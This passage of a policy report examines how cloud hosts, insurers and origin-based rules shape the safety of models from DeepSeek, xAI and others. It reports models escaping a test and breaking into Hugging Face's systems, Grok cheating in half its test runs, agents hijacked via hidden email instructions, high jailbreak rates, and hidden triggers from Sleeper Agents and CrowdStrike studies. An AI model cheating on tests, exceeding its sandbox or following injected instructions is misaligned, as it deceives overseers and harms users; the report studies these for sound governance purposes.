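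In late September, Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all its customers (Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*). It said it had spent the previous month working closely with xAI "to enhance responsible design" and had tested the model for safety, but it didn't specify what xAI had changed (Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*). The results were still poor enough that Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025) warns that the model is "less aligned" than others the company sold directly and more prone to explicit content. xAI therefore lost more than two months of sales through Microsoft, but Microsoft didn't require Grok 4 to be as safe as competing models before selling it.

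Microsoft was stricter with a later version, Grok 4.20. It reports in *grok-4-20-reasoning* that its evaluations found the model "less safe" than others it sells directly, with higher risks of hateful, sexual and violent content and of material glorifying self-harm. Jailbreaks also succeeded significantly more often than on other models. Microsoft had said that customers "should" use its content filter and a system safety message (a standing instruction telling the model what to avoid) with Grok 4. It requires both for Grok 4.20, though it expects that they "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

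Few companies are this blunt about a product they sell. A buyer can learn more about Grok's weaknesses from this entry than from most supplier questionnaires. But Microsoft put the model on general sale and left customers to find out which harms its filters miss.

Amazon took longer to list Grok. AWS added its first xAI model, Grok 4.3, to Bedrock on June 15, 2026 (AWS, *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Grok 4.6 followed on August 19, with an option to keep customers' data inside the United States (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026). Nine days later, AWS (2026) added Grok 4.6 to GovCloud, its separate cloud for American agencies and their contractors.

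GSA's testers had judged the older Grok 4 unfit for general use on the agency's own platform. Grok 4.6 may be safer, but its successor, Grok 4.7, cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests. Amazon also sells Grok 4.7, and AWS's *xAI* recommends it for "long-running agents".

### What hosting fixes and what it leaves

When a customer uses R1 through Microsoft, its data and the model's answer take the following route:

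1. The customer's software sends a prompt to Microsoft's servers.
2. Microsoft's filter checks the prompt and may block it.
3. R1 writes an answer on those servers, using weights that Microsoft has already downloaded.
4. The filter checks the answer and may block it.
5. The customer receives the answer.

DeepSeek receives none of the data, so the objection that data reaches China no longer applies. The customer has to trust Microsoft with the data instead, as most large companies already do with their email.

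Step 3 is the same as it would be in Hangzhou, because the model has the same political biases, complies with the same harmful requests and is as easy to hijack. Suppose a bank uses an R1 agent to sort its email, and a message contains hidden instructions to forward a customer's file to a stranger. If the agent follows them, the file leaves the bank even though every server involved was American. To prevent this, the host would have to recognise the attack at step 2 or limit what the agent can send.

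Filters can greatly reduce the number of dangerous answers that reach users. If a model complies with 40% of dangerous requests and a filter blocks three-quarters of the resulting answers, users still get answers to 10% of those requests. With the same filter, a model that complies with 8% lets users get answers to only 2%. The safer model keeps its advantage unless the filter is especially good at catching the kinds of dangerous answers the less safe model gives.

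A filter also covers only some kinds of harm. Microsoft's standard categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a polite phishing email fits none of them. Microsoft has separate tools for detecting attacks such as jailbreaks. Amazon and Google also sell filters, Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor, and recommended them to customers using R1. A customer who ignores that advice gets the data protection of an American cloud, but the model keeps much of its original behaviour.

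### Why one host's withdrawal costs little

A cloud company can seriously damage a business that depends on its servers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 because of violent posts, and Parler was offline for about a month. DeepSeek and xAI are less exposed because both run their main services on their own computers. If a cloud company stopped offering their models, they would lose a sales channel, but their own apps would continue to work.

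For open-weight models, even the sales channel is easy to replace. In February 2026 Amazon added DeepSeek V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to Bedrock, along with models from MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026)). Microsoft's catalogue also had DeepSeek V3.2, and Microsoft's *Moonshot AI* lists Kimi K2.5. If Microsoft dropped both models, a customer could get the same weights from Amazon, probably after a few days of work on its own software.

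A developer might not lose any money if a cloud platform stops hosting its model. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model and charge for it without paying DeepSeek.

xAI has more at stake, because its current models are closed and a cloud company needs its agreement to sell them. If xAI earned $40 million a year through Microsoft and customers responsible for 70% of that moved to Amazon or to xAI's own service, it would lose $12 million. The loss would be much larger if Amazon withdrew at the same time.

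A withdrawal could also leave users less safe. Customers who move from Microsoft to a cheaper host lose Microsoft's default filter, and the new host may have none. Hosts also may not offer the safest version of a model. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many hosts, no company had served MAI-DS-R1 since December 12, 2025, according to a January 2026 copy of OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*. The underlying R1 was almost a year old by then, so age may explain this better than indifference to safety.

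Model repositories also have limited power to restrict access, because users can get models elsewhere. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained on a message board full of racist posts and then deployed on that board. This was a rare case of a host removing a model because of how it behaved, but people had already made copies. 404 Media reported that after the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people in 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed a Chinese model, users could still download it from ModelScope, Alibaba's repository.

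### What the clouds gain and risk

Cloud companies earn money when customers run models, whoever made them, and a customer who can't find a model on one platform may take other business elsewhere too. Amazon said in late 2025 that it chose which models to add by watching customers' needs and technical advances, and that Bedrock had reached nearly 100 models (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models*). Amazon has continued to add Chinese models, including GLM 5 from Z.ai and MiniMax M2.5 in March 2026 (AWS's *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

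Some of the newest Chinese models are harder to run on Amazon's cloud, for technical reasons that apparently have nothing to do with safety. Amazon Bedrock lets customers import their own models only if the architecture is on an approved list. AWS Deployment Reference's *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026) reports that none of the five leading Chinese models met this requirement in August 2026, and calls this "an architecture problem, not a size problem".

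Free weights are especially attractive to a cloud company because it can keep revenue it would otherwise share with a developer. They can also reduce its costs. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft DeepSeek*, reports that in June Microsoft was considering running a retrained DeepSeek V4 on its own servers as a cheaper model for Copilot Cowork, an office assistant that used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Some users were giving the assistant hundreds of tasks a week, and the bills were high. Microsoft was considering the DeepSeek model a year after telling the Senate that its staff couldn't use DeepSeek's app. The two positions are consistent if the main worry is where the data goes.

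A cloud company that knowingly sold a dangerous model without warning customers could face lawsuits and bad publicity after a serious incident. Warnings and compulsory filters reduce that risk while letting the company keep the sale. They also help customers, but the prospect of losing revenue discourages the company from going further and excluding the model. Microsoft and Amazon have a further conflict of interest because they have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models compete with those they would be excluding.

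Compulsory filters may still put a little pressure on a developer. If two models are equally capable and have the same price, but one comes with a warning, a required filter and advice to run extra tests, customers have a reason to choose the other. If the filter and tests would cost a customer $50,000, the developer of that model has to offer something worth $50,000 more to win the sale. It could avoid this disadvantage by improving its safeguards, and unlike DeepSeek under the DHS order, it could see from Microsoft's published scores which weaknesses to fix.

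## Insurers

An insurer that covers a business using a risky model has agreed to pay for some of the damage the model causes, so it has a strong reason to find out how the model behaves. Insurers have rarely done so so far. Most policies don't mention AI, and a growing number exclude it regardless of which model the business uses.

### How cover could reward a safer developer

An insurer can influence a customer at several points. Before selling a policy, it assesses the risk with a questionnaire, an audit or its own tests. It then sets a price and can exclude some losses or attach conditions, such as requiring a person to approve any payment before an AI agent makes it. After an accident, it investigates the claim and may refuse to pay if the customer broke the conditions.

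Suppose two developers each want $10 million of cover against claims from customers whose files are destroyed by the developer's AI agents. The first has weak safeguards and a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so its expected annual loss is $200,000. The second has good safeguards and a 0.5% chance, so its expected annual loss is $50,000. If the insurer adds 25% for its costs and profit, the first developer pays a premium of $250,000 and the second pays $62,500. These premiums are 2.5% and about 0.6% of the coverage limit, within the 0.3% to 3% that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives as typical for technology companies' professional liability cover. Adding the second developer's safeguards would cut the first developer's premium by $187,500 a year, so it would have good reason to add them if they cost $100,000 a year.

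If the insurer can't tell the two developers apart, it charges both $156,250, based on their average expected loss. Adding safeguards wouldn't lower the first developer's premium. The second pays two and a half times what its own risk would justify and may drop its cover, much as the good cars leave Akerlof's market. If it does, the insurer is left with the riskier customer and has to charge $250,000.

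Insurance can make a developer less safe. An uninsured developer that pays its own claims would spend $100,000 on safety to avoid $150,000 in expected losses. Once an insurer bears those losses at a fixed price, the developer is better off keeping its $100,000. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers reduce it by making customers pay the first part of each loss. To reward safety, they also need some way to measure it.

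### The exclusions of 2026

American insurers take much of their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO gave them three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel |
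| CG 40 48 | General liability cover for personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy section on products and completed work |

Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can "create content or responses". This definition fits every chatbot. If a retailer's chatbot libels a customer, CG 40 47 removes the retailer's cover, however safe the model it chose. Under the lifting test, no improvement to a model would end the exclusion.

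Many insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway, have asked state regulators for permission to use such exclusions. More than 60 did so in 2026, and regulators approved over 80% of requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the research, advocates having licensed organisations check AI systems.

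It is less clear how many businesses have lost cover. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. The headline refers to policies, but the records come from state filings, and one filing could affect many policies or none. AIG, for example, asked for permission to use exclusions but said it had no current plans to do so. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that by November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

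Some insurers wrote broader terms of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover because the other side's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

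Verisk confirmed on July 10 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Insurers including MSIG and QBE have since been reviewing their cyber policies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). One uncertainty is whether a policy that covers harmful acts by "users" also covers an agent that acts by itself, since "users" may mean only employees and contractors.

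A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI risks that the insurer never priced, and the insurer can't offer a discount for reducing a risk it hasn't priced. Such "silent" cover may account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to an industry study described by Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

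A few firms sell policies that explicitly cover AI. CSIS describes the following examples.

| Provider | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Performance below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer set the target for one particular use |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented facts, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer, and the agent needs a certificate |
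| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

Munich Re's approach gives customers a reason to choose a reliable model. If a bank insures a mortgage-screening tool against an error rate above 3%, a model that makes fewer mistakes should be cheaper to insure. But the same model might help plan a fraud for anyone who asked, and the policy would not cover that.

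AIUC comes closest to insuring against unsafe behaviour. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Unlike a SOC 2 audit, it involves testing what the agent does, and outside evaluators repeat the tests every quarter. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* lists invented facts, unauthorised actions, leaked data and security weaknesses among the risks it addresses.

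ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, became a named policyholder in February 2026 after its agents passed the certification tests. Those agents can run on language models from several developers, so the certificate is not a rating of any one model. An agent built on a model with weak safeguards should do worse in the tests, but the company using the model could add filters until the agent passed.

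The researcher Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if agents they certified caused losses. How strict this keeps them depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing on to other insurers.

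None of these firms appears to publish different prices for different models. Insurers in the ordinary market would find such prices hard to set, because they usually can't see which model a customer uses. In a 2025 survey, members of the Lloyd's insurance market said they collected little data on customers' AI when assessing risks.

### What developers can buy for themselves

Most specialist policies protect companies that use AI. Developers need cover for potentially far larger claims, from all their customers and from anyone else their models harm. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. One source put the figure significantly lower, and all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from lawsuits. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI used, said that insurers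 didn't yet have enough capacity for model providers.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors was five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Anthropic was using its own resources to help pay for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI has discussed setting up a "captive", an insurer it would own and fund with investors' money (PYMNTS). A captive can pay claims, but it is a poor check on safety because the developer controls it.

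Developers also hold ordinary business policies. Trout says they practically need general liability and cyber cover to sell to large companies. He is almost certain that the existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers therefore have little reason to ask whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

There is no public record of a challenger having to improve its safeguards to get insured. Policies are usually confidential, so an insurer may have demanded this of xAI or Mistral without outsiders learning of it. High legal costs don't prove that an insurer was involved. SpaceX set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok. That is more than OpenAI's entire reported insurance cover, and SpaceX may have to pay most of it itself.

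### Insurers as private regulators

The main advocate of using insurance to make AI safer is Cristian Trout, a research fellow at AIUC. AIUC stands to benefit if policymakers accept his argument, though he did the research before joining the company. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he points to fire insurers that encouraged brick buildings in Philadelphia and car insurers that funded crash-test ratings.

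Nuclear power shows that insurers can sometimes price a danger before they have much experience of it. When the industry was young and had little accident data, insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. American Nuclear Insurers also employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to the results. However, the plants have a strict federal regulator too, so insurers can't take all the credit for their safety.

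Trout argues that an insurer could correct a developer's incentives because it isn't competing to release the next model. Safety research also helps a developer's competitors, so each developer does too little of it. An insurer that covers the whole industry would gain from fewer accidents at every company and could afford to fund the research.

He expects the benefit to be largest for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, and much smaller for everyday faults. Customers have little reason to leave a developer over harm to outsiders, but an insurer that had to pay the victims would have a direct interest in preventing it.

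### What happened with cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) is much more doubtful. It argues that insurers tried to play a similar role in cybersecurity and largely failed.

Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks because companies had no general duty to report them and often kept them secret. Insurers didn't foresee the surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. After the surge began in 2019, they doubled or tripled many premiums. They also relied on questionnaires that missed how a customer had set up its protections, and stricter checks might have driven customers to a competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so improving security often didn't lower a company's premium.

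The lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which protections had failed, in case a claimant used the findings in court. This kept the insurers from learning which protections worked.

Others judge insurers' record more favorably. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, standard in business. Trout adds that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly forms. He also thinks AI is easier to test than a nuclear plant, since an insurer can cheaply attack a live model to see how it responds.

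Public tests such as Gray Swan's could help insurers compare models, but they measure how often a model misbehaves, and an insurer also needs to know what a failure costs. Those costs vary enormously, from the C$812 that Air Canada lost when its chatbot misinformed a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, two cases that CSIS contrasts. Even if an insurer can't work out the right discount for known protections, it could still require them before selling a policy, as cyber insurers do.

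### Losses that arrive together

Insurance normally works because only a few customers have an accident in any one year. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the accidents are unrelated, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. But if all the customers use the same AI model and a single fault causes every loss, the insurer pays nothing in most years and has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion.

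Kalinich says insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Because of this danger, insurers may not always favour the safest models. An insurer worried about having too many customers on one popular model has a reason to prefer businesses that use a less popular rival, even if that model is somewhat less safe.

Some harms would cost more than any insurance policy would pay. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much themselves, but a loss that size would probably bankrupt many smaller developers. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has no further financial reason to care how much larger it gets. The article proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top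 of compensation, to penalise developers for risks nobody can insure.

### Strict liability and compulsory cover

A developer has little need for liability insurance if its victims can't win in court. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on a draft report from California's working group on frontier AI therefore argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. They criticise the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer took too little care, and courts often compare its conduct with industry practice, so a careless developer may win if the whole industry is careless. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

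Trout favours strict liability for catastrophes because insurers would then gain more from preventing harm than from hiring good lawyers. He cites American factories, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 after states made employers liable for them. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that more liability won't help if insurers can't measure the risk or don't know which safeguards work. They would start by making incident reporting compulsory. The two sides agree on this step, since Trout also wants insurers to share incident data.

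A government could also require developers to buy insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory cover modelled on that for nuclear power. Trout warns that a broad requirement with a limit of around $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would compete on price, exclude disasters and wait for claims before judging the risk, while the largest developers would use captives (insurers they own).

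He would instead require a few developers of the most advanced models to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and would ban captives. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the limit a year, so $300 million would cost $18 million to $30 million annually. He expects too few insurers to offer more than about $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), or the government could force insurers to share the risk.

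Trout's plan would do little about most challengers, because it covers the developers ahead of them. He suggests that smaller developers could carry less insurance, depending on how much they do. If they joined a mutual, their leading competitors would help decide what they paid and which safeguards they needed. Those competitors know the most about the technology, but they would also gain from making safety rules expensive for newcomers.

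CSIS doubts that the nuclear model transfers easily. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while businesses have built the same AI models into millions of processes. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and expect a market to develop as it did for cyber risks. According to the industry study *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cover in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. Researchers from AIUC, Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the study.

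### Free weights from abroad

A foreign developer that gives away its weights can largely ignore American insurers. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that disclaims liability, and an American who won damages against it might struggle to collect them in China. If Congress made insurance compulsory, DeepSeek could stop selling its hosted service to Americans, who could still download its models.

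China's government is also trying to make insurance for AI easier to get. Guidelines from March 2026 support specialised cover and reserve funds for AI and other technologies, to speed up their adoption. A Chinese developer may therefore find cover at home without meeting an American insurer's conditions.

Insurers could still put pressure on the developer through a business that uses its model:

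1. The insurer asks the business which model it uses and how it controls it.
2. The insurer tests the system or consults public results, then raises the premium, adds a condition or refuses cover.
3. The business adds protections or changes to another model.
4. The developer loses a user, and any money that user was paying.

Insurers have only begun to ask the necessary questions. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* suggests that they ask how a business limits what its agents can reach and whether employees use unauthorised AI tools. The law firm expects businesses with poor answers to pay higher premiums or lose some cover. These questions would help an insurer judge how well a business controls its AI, but not whether the model it chose is easy to hijack.

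Open weights have an advantage for insurers because a business that runs a model on its own servers can let the insurer test the exact version and promise not to change it, whereas the developer of a hosted model may replace it during the policy. With an open-weight model, the insurer has no developer to sue after paying a claim, but developers of closed models usually cap their liability, which limits how much an insurer could recover from them anyway.

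The route often ends at the third step. Suppose a delivery company runs its booking agent on a free Chinese model, and its insurer adds $40,000 to the premium because attackers can easily hijack the agent. The company keeps the model and buys a $15,000 filter that satisfies the insurer. The agent becomes safer, but the developer loses nothing and may never hear of the problem. Even if the company changed models, the developer would lose no revenue, because the model is free.

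## Whether national origin is itself a safety ground

An insurer mainly wants to know whether a model will cause losses, wherever its developer is based. Several US measures instead treat a Chinese developer as a risk regardless of how its models perform in tests. Supporters of these measures worry that China's government could demand users' data, have developers train hidden behaviour into their models, or shape the models' answers. Critics reply that a developer's country is a poor guide to how safe its models are, and that rules based on country shield American companies from competition while leaving unsafe American models in use.

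### The case for excluding by origin

The argument for treating national origin as a safety ground starts from Chinese law. *DeepSeek* (2025), by the Center for Internet Security, an American cyber defence nonprofit, says China's intelligence, data security and counter-espionage laws let the Communist Party collect data from any company based there. Under such laws, even honest managers at DeepSeek could have to hand over a user's prompts. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin used the same reasoning in the DHS order.

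A government with that much power over a developer could also have it train a hidden trigger into a model. For example, the model might write faulty code when a prompt includes the name of a particular American contractor. Testers would be unlikely to try that name, and running the model on the buyer's own servers would not remove the trigger.

The Center for Internet Security also reports that DeepSeek's website contained what looked like a hidden backdoor, with code that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the United States. A second group of experts confirmed the link, though one of them saw no data sent in his tests. The flaw was in the website, so it is evidence about DeepSeek's service but not much evidence about the model's weights.

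The third worry is the content of the models' answers. Chinese rules from 2023 require chatbots to reflect "socialist core values". NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested DeepSeek's chatbot with prompts about Chinese, Russian and Iranian false claims, and found that its answers advanced the Chinese government's position 60% of the time.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went furthest in treating national origin as a safety ground. After his department tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, he said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The tests covered one foreign developer, but his statement would also apply to others, such as France's Mistral.

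### The case against

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security. The ministry is not neutral, and China itself blocks ChatGPT, but part of its objection holds up. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, notes that several of Mullin's privacy concerns could also apply to American models, since every major chatbot receives its users' prompts. American and Chinese models differ in which government can demand those prompts.

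The House of Representatives restricted an American company's AI product over data security without excluding it permanently. It banned Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 because congressional data might reach cloud services the House had not approved, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. In September 2025, the House announced that it would introduce Copilot with extra legal and data protections. Microsoft could regain access by changing how it handled data, but the same changes would not resolve an objection to DeepSeek being a Chinese company. TechSpot adds that the Navy later said its DeepSeek warning reflected an existing rule on public AI tools, which also covered ChatGPT.

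National origin is also a poor guide to a model's safety. A ban on Chinese AI would still let an agency buy Nvidia's Nemotron, the easiest model to hijack in Gray Swan's tests, and Grok, which cheated in half its runs.

Chinese testers have found large differences among Chinese models too. In July 2025 the state-backed research institute CAICT graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated one as "controllable" risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, so buyers can't use them to pick safer models.

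Excluding models by national origin is a crude rule, but it can still be worth having if testing each model is too expensive or doesn't work. Suppose an agency is choosing among five Chinese and five American models, and four of the Chinese models and two of the American ones are easy to hijack. Excluding the Chinese models removes four bad ones and one good one, but two of the remaining five are still bad. Testing all ten at $20,000 each costs $200,000 and finds all six. That is worth the cost for an agency about to give an AI agent access to its email. But if the agency fears a hidden trigger, the same tests may find nothing, and it must judge whom to trust. Much of the dispute is therefore about which dangers a buyer can test for.

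### What US testers found in DeepSeek's models

The main evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

R1-0528, the most secure of DeepSeek's three models, complied with 94% of jailbroken requests, and its agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey an attacker. In the simulated environment used for the hijacking test, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

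These gaps are too large to dismiss, but CAISI was comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American developers with the best safety grades. It didn't include Grok, Gemini or Llama, so its results don't show how DeepSeek compared with the other American developers.

In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automatic jailbreaking method on 50 harmful prompts, and DeepSeek's R1 complied with all of them. In the same comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86%, and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26%. The two OpenAI models therefore differed by 60 percentage points, far more than the 4 points between R1 and Llama 3.1.

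CAISI also ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers. Microsoft's hosted version has a content filter on by default, which should stop some of the answers CAISI counted as failures. Testing the weights without a filter is the right test if the concern is a criminal who downloads the model, since he would not install one, but it is less informative about a product that an agency would buy from an American cloud provider.

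CAISI measured propaganda only for the Chinese Communist Party and did not test whether a model favours its American owner or another government. This follows from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and look for foreign influence in them.

### Newer Chinese models

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using whichever of 31 public attacks worked best for each model and task. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than the other open-weight models but less well than closed American ones.

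GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on known flaws in Chrome's code. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. This may still be consistent with CAISI's result, because CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, which a hacker can leave out.

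The misuse comparison again favoured the American models. CAISI tested them with all their developers' filters on and tested GLM-5.2 as bare weights. It warns that a hosted version of GLM-5.2 might do better or worse. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's refusals, so the results show only how easy it is to misuse the model by prompting.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, like GLM-5.2, would help build attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a network. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so these figures compare how dangerous the models could be, not how readily they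 would help with an attack.

CAISI (2026) reported only on the ability and cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In the 2025 tests, an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar results, but V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Findings about a model can be out of date within months. A developer's nationality is convenient for lawmakers because it rarely changes, but it is a rather poor guide to the current product.

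Some testers group models by openness instead of nationality. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, compares open-weight models with the closed frontier. It estimates that GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind in hacking ability, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models in 2025. Openness is a more useful category than nationality for criminal misuse, because users can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model as easily as from a Chinese one.

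### Faulty code after political prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) suggests that China's political rules can make a model worse at unrelated work. The American security firm tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, varying only the description of whom the code was for, such as an industrial control system "based in Tibet". It tried 121 descriptions and repeated each task five times with each, for 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model judged how secure the code was. A human check of 85 answers found that this judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

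R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any trigger words and in 27.2% when the code was for the control system in Tibet. It wrote 250 programs for each description, so 68 were vulnerable instead of about 48. With 121 descriptions, a few differences this large would occur by chance. But CrowdStrike also found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and chance is unlikely to explain effects for exactly the subjects the Chinese government is sensitive about.

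In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike had DeepSeek's R1 build a website for a Uyghur community group. The site had a sign-up form and a page for managing accounts, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could have opened the management page and seen the members' data. The website R1 built for a football fan club had milder flaws. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so none of this came from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

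CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended this. It suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Party's line, and that R1 came to associate certain names with something bad and behaved badly when they appeared. If so, the study supports the argument about origin even though nobody planted a trigger. Chinese regulation would still have made R1 a worse tool for some customers, and running it on an American server would not have helped them.

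The study provides less evidence on whether the fault is peculiar to Chinese models. CrowdStrike's comparison shows only two Western open-weight models, both unnamed, and most of the political descriptions concerned China. CrowdStrike didn't look as hard for subjects that might trigger the fault in an American model, and it acknowledges that other models may have similar biases. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, compares the finding with an American case from the same month, in which Grok told some users that Elon Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

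### Can anyone find a hidden trigger?

Researchers have shown that models can have hidden triggers that are hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. When the researchers provoked other bad behaviour and trained against it, some models became better at hiding the trigger.

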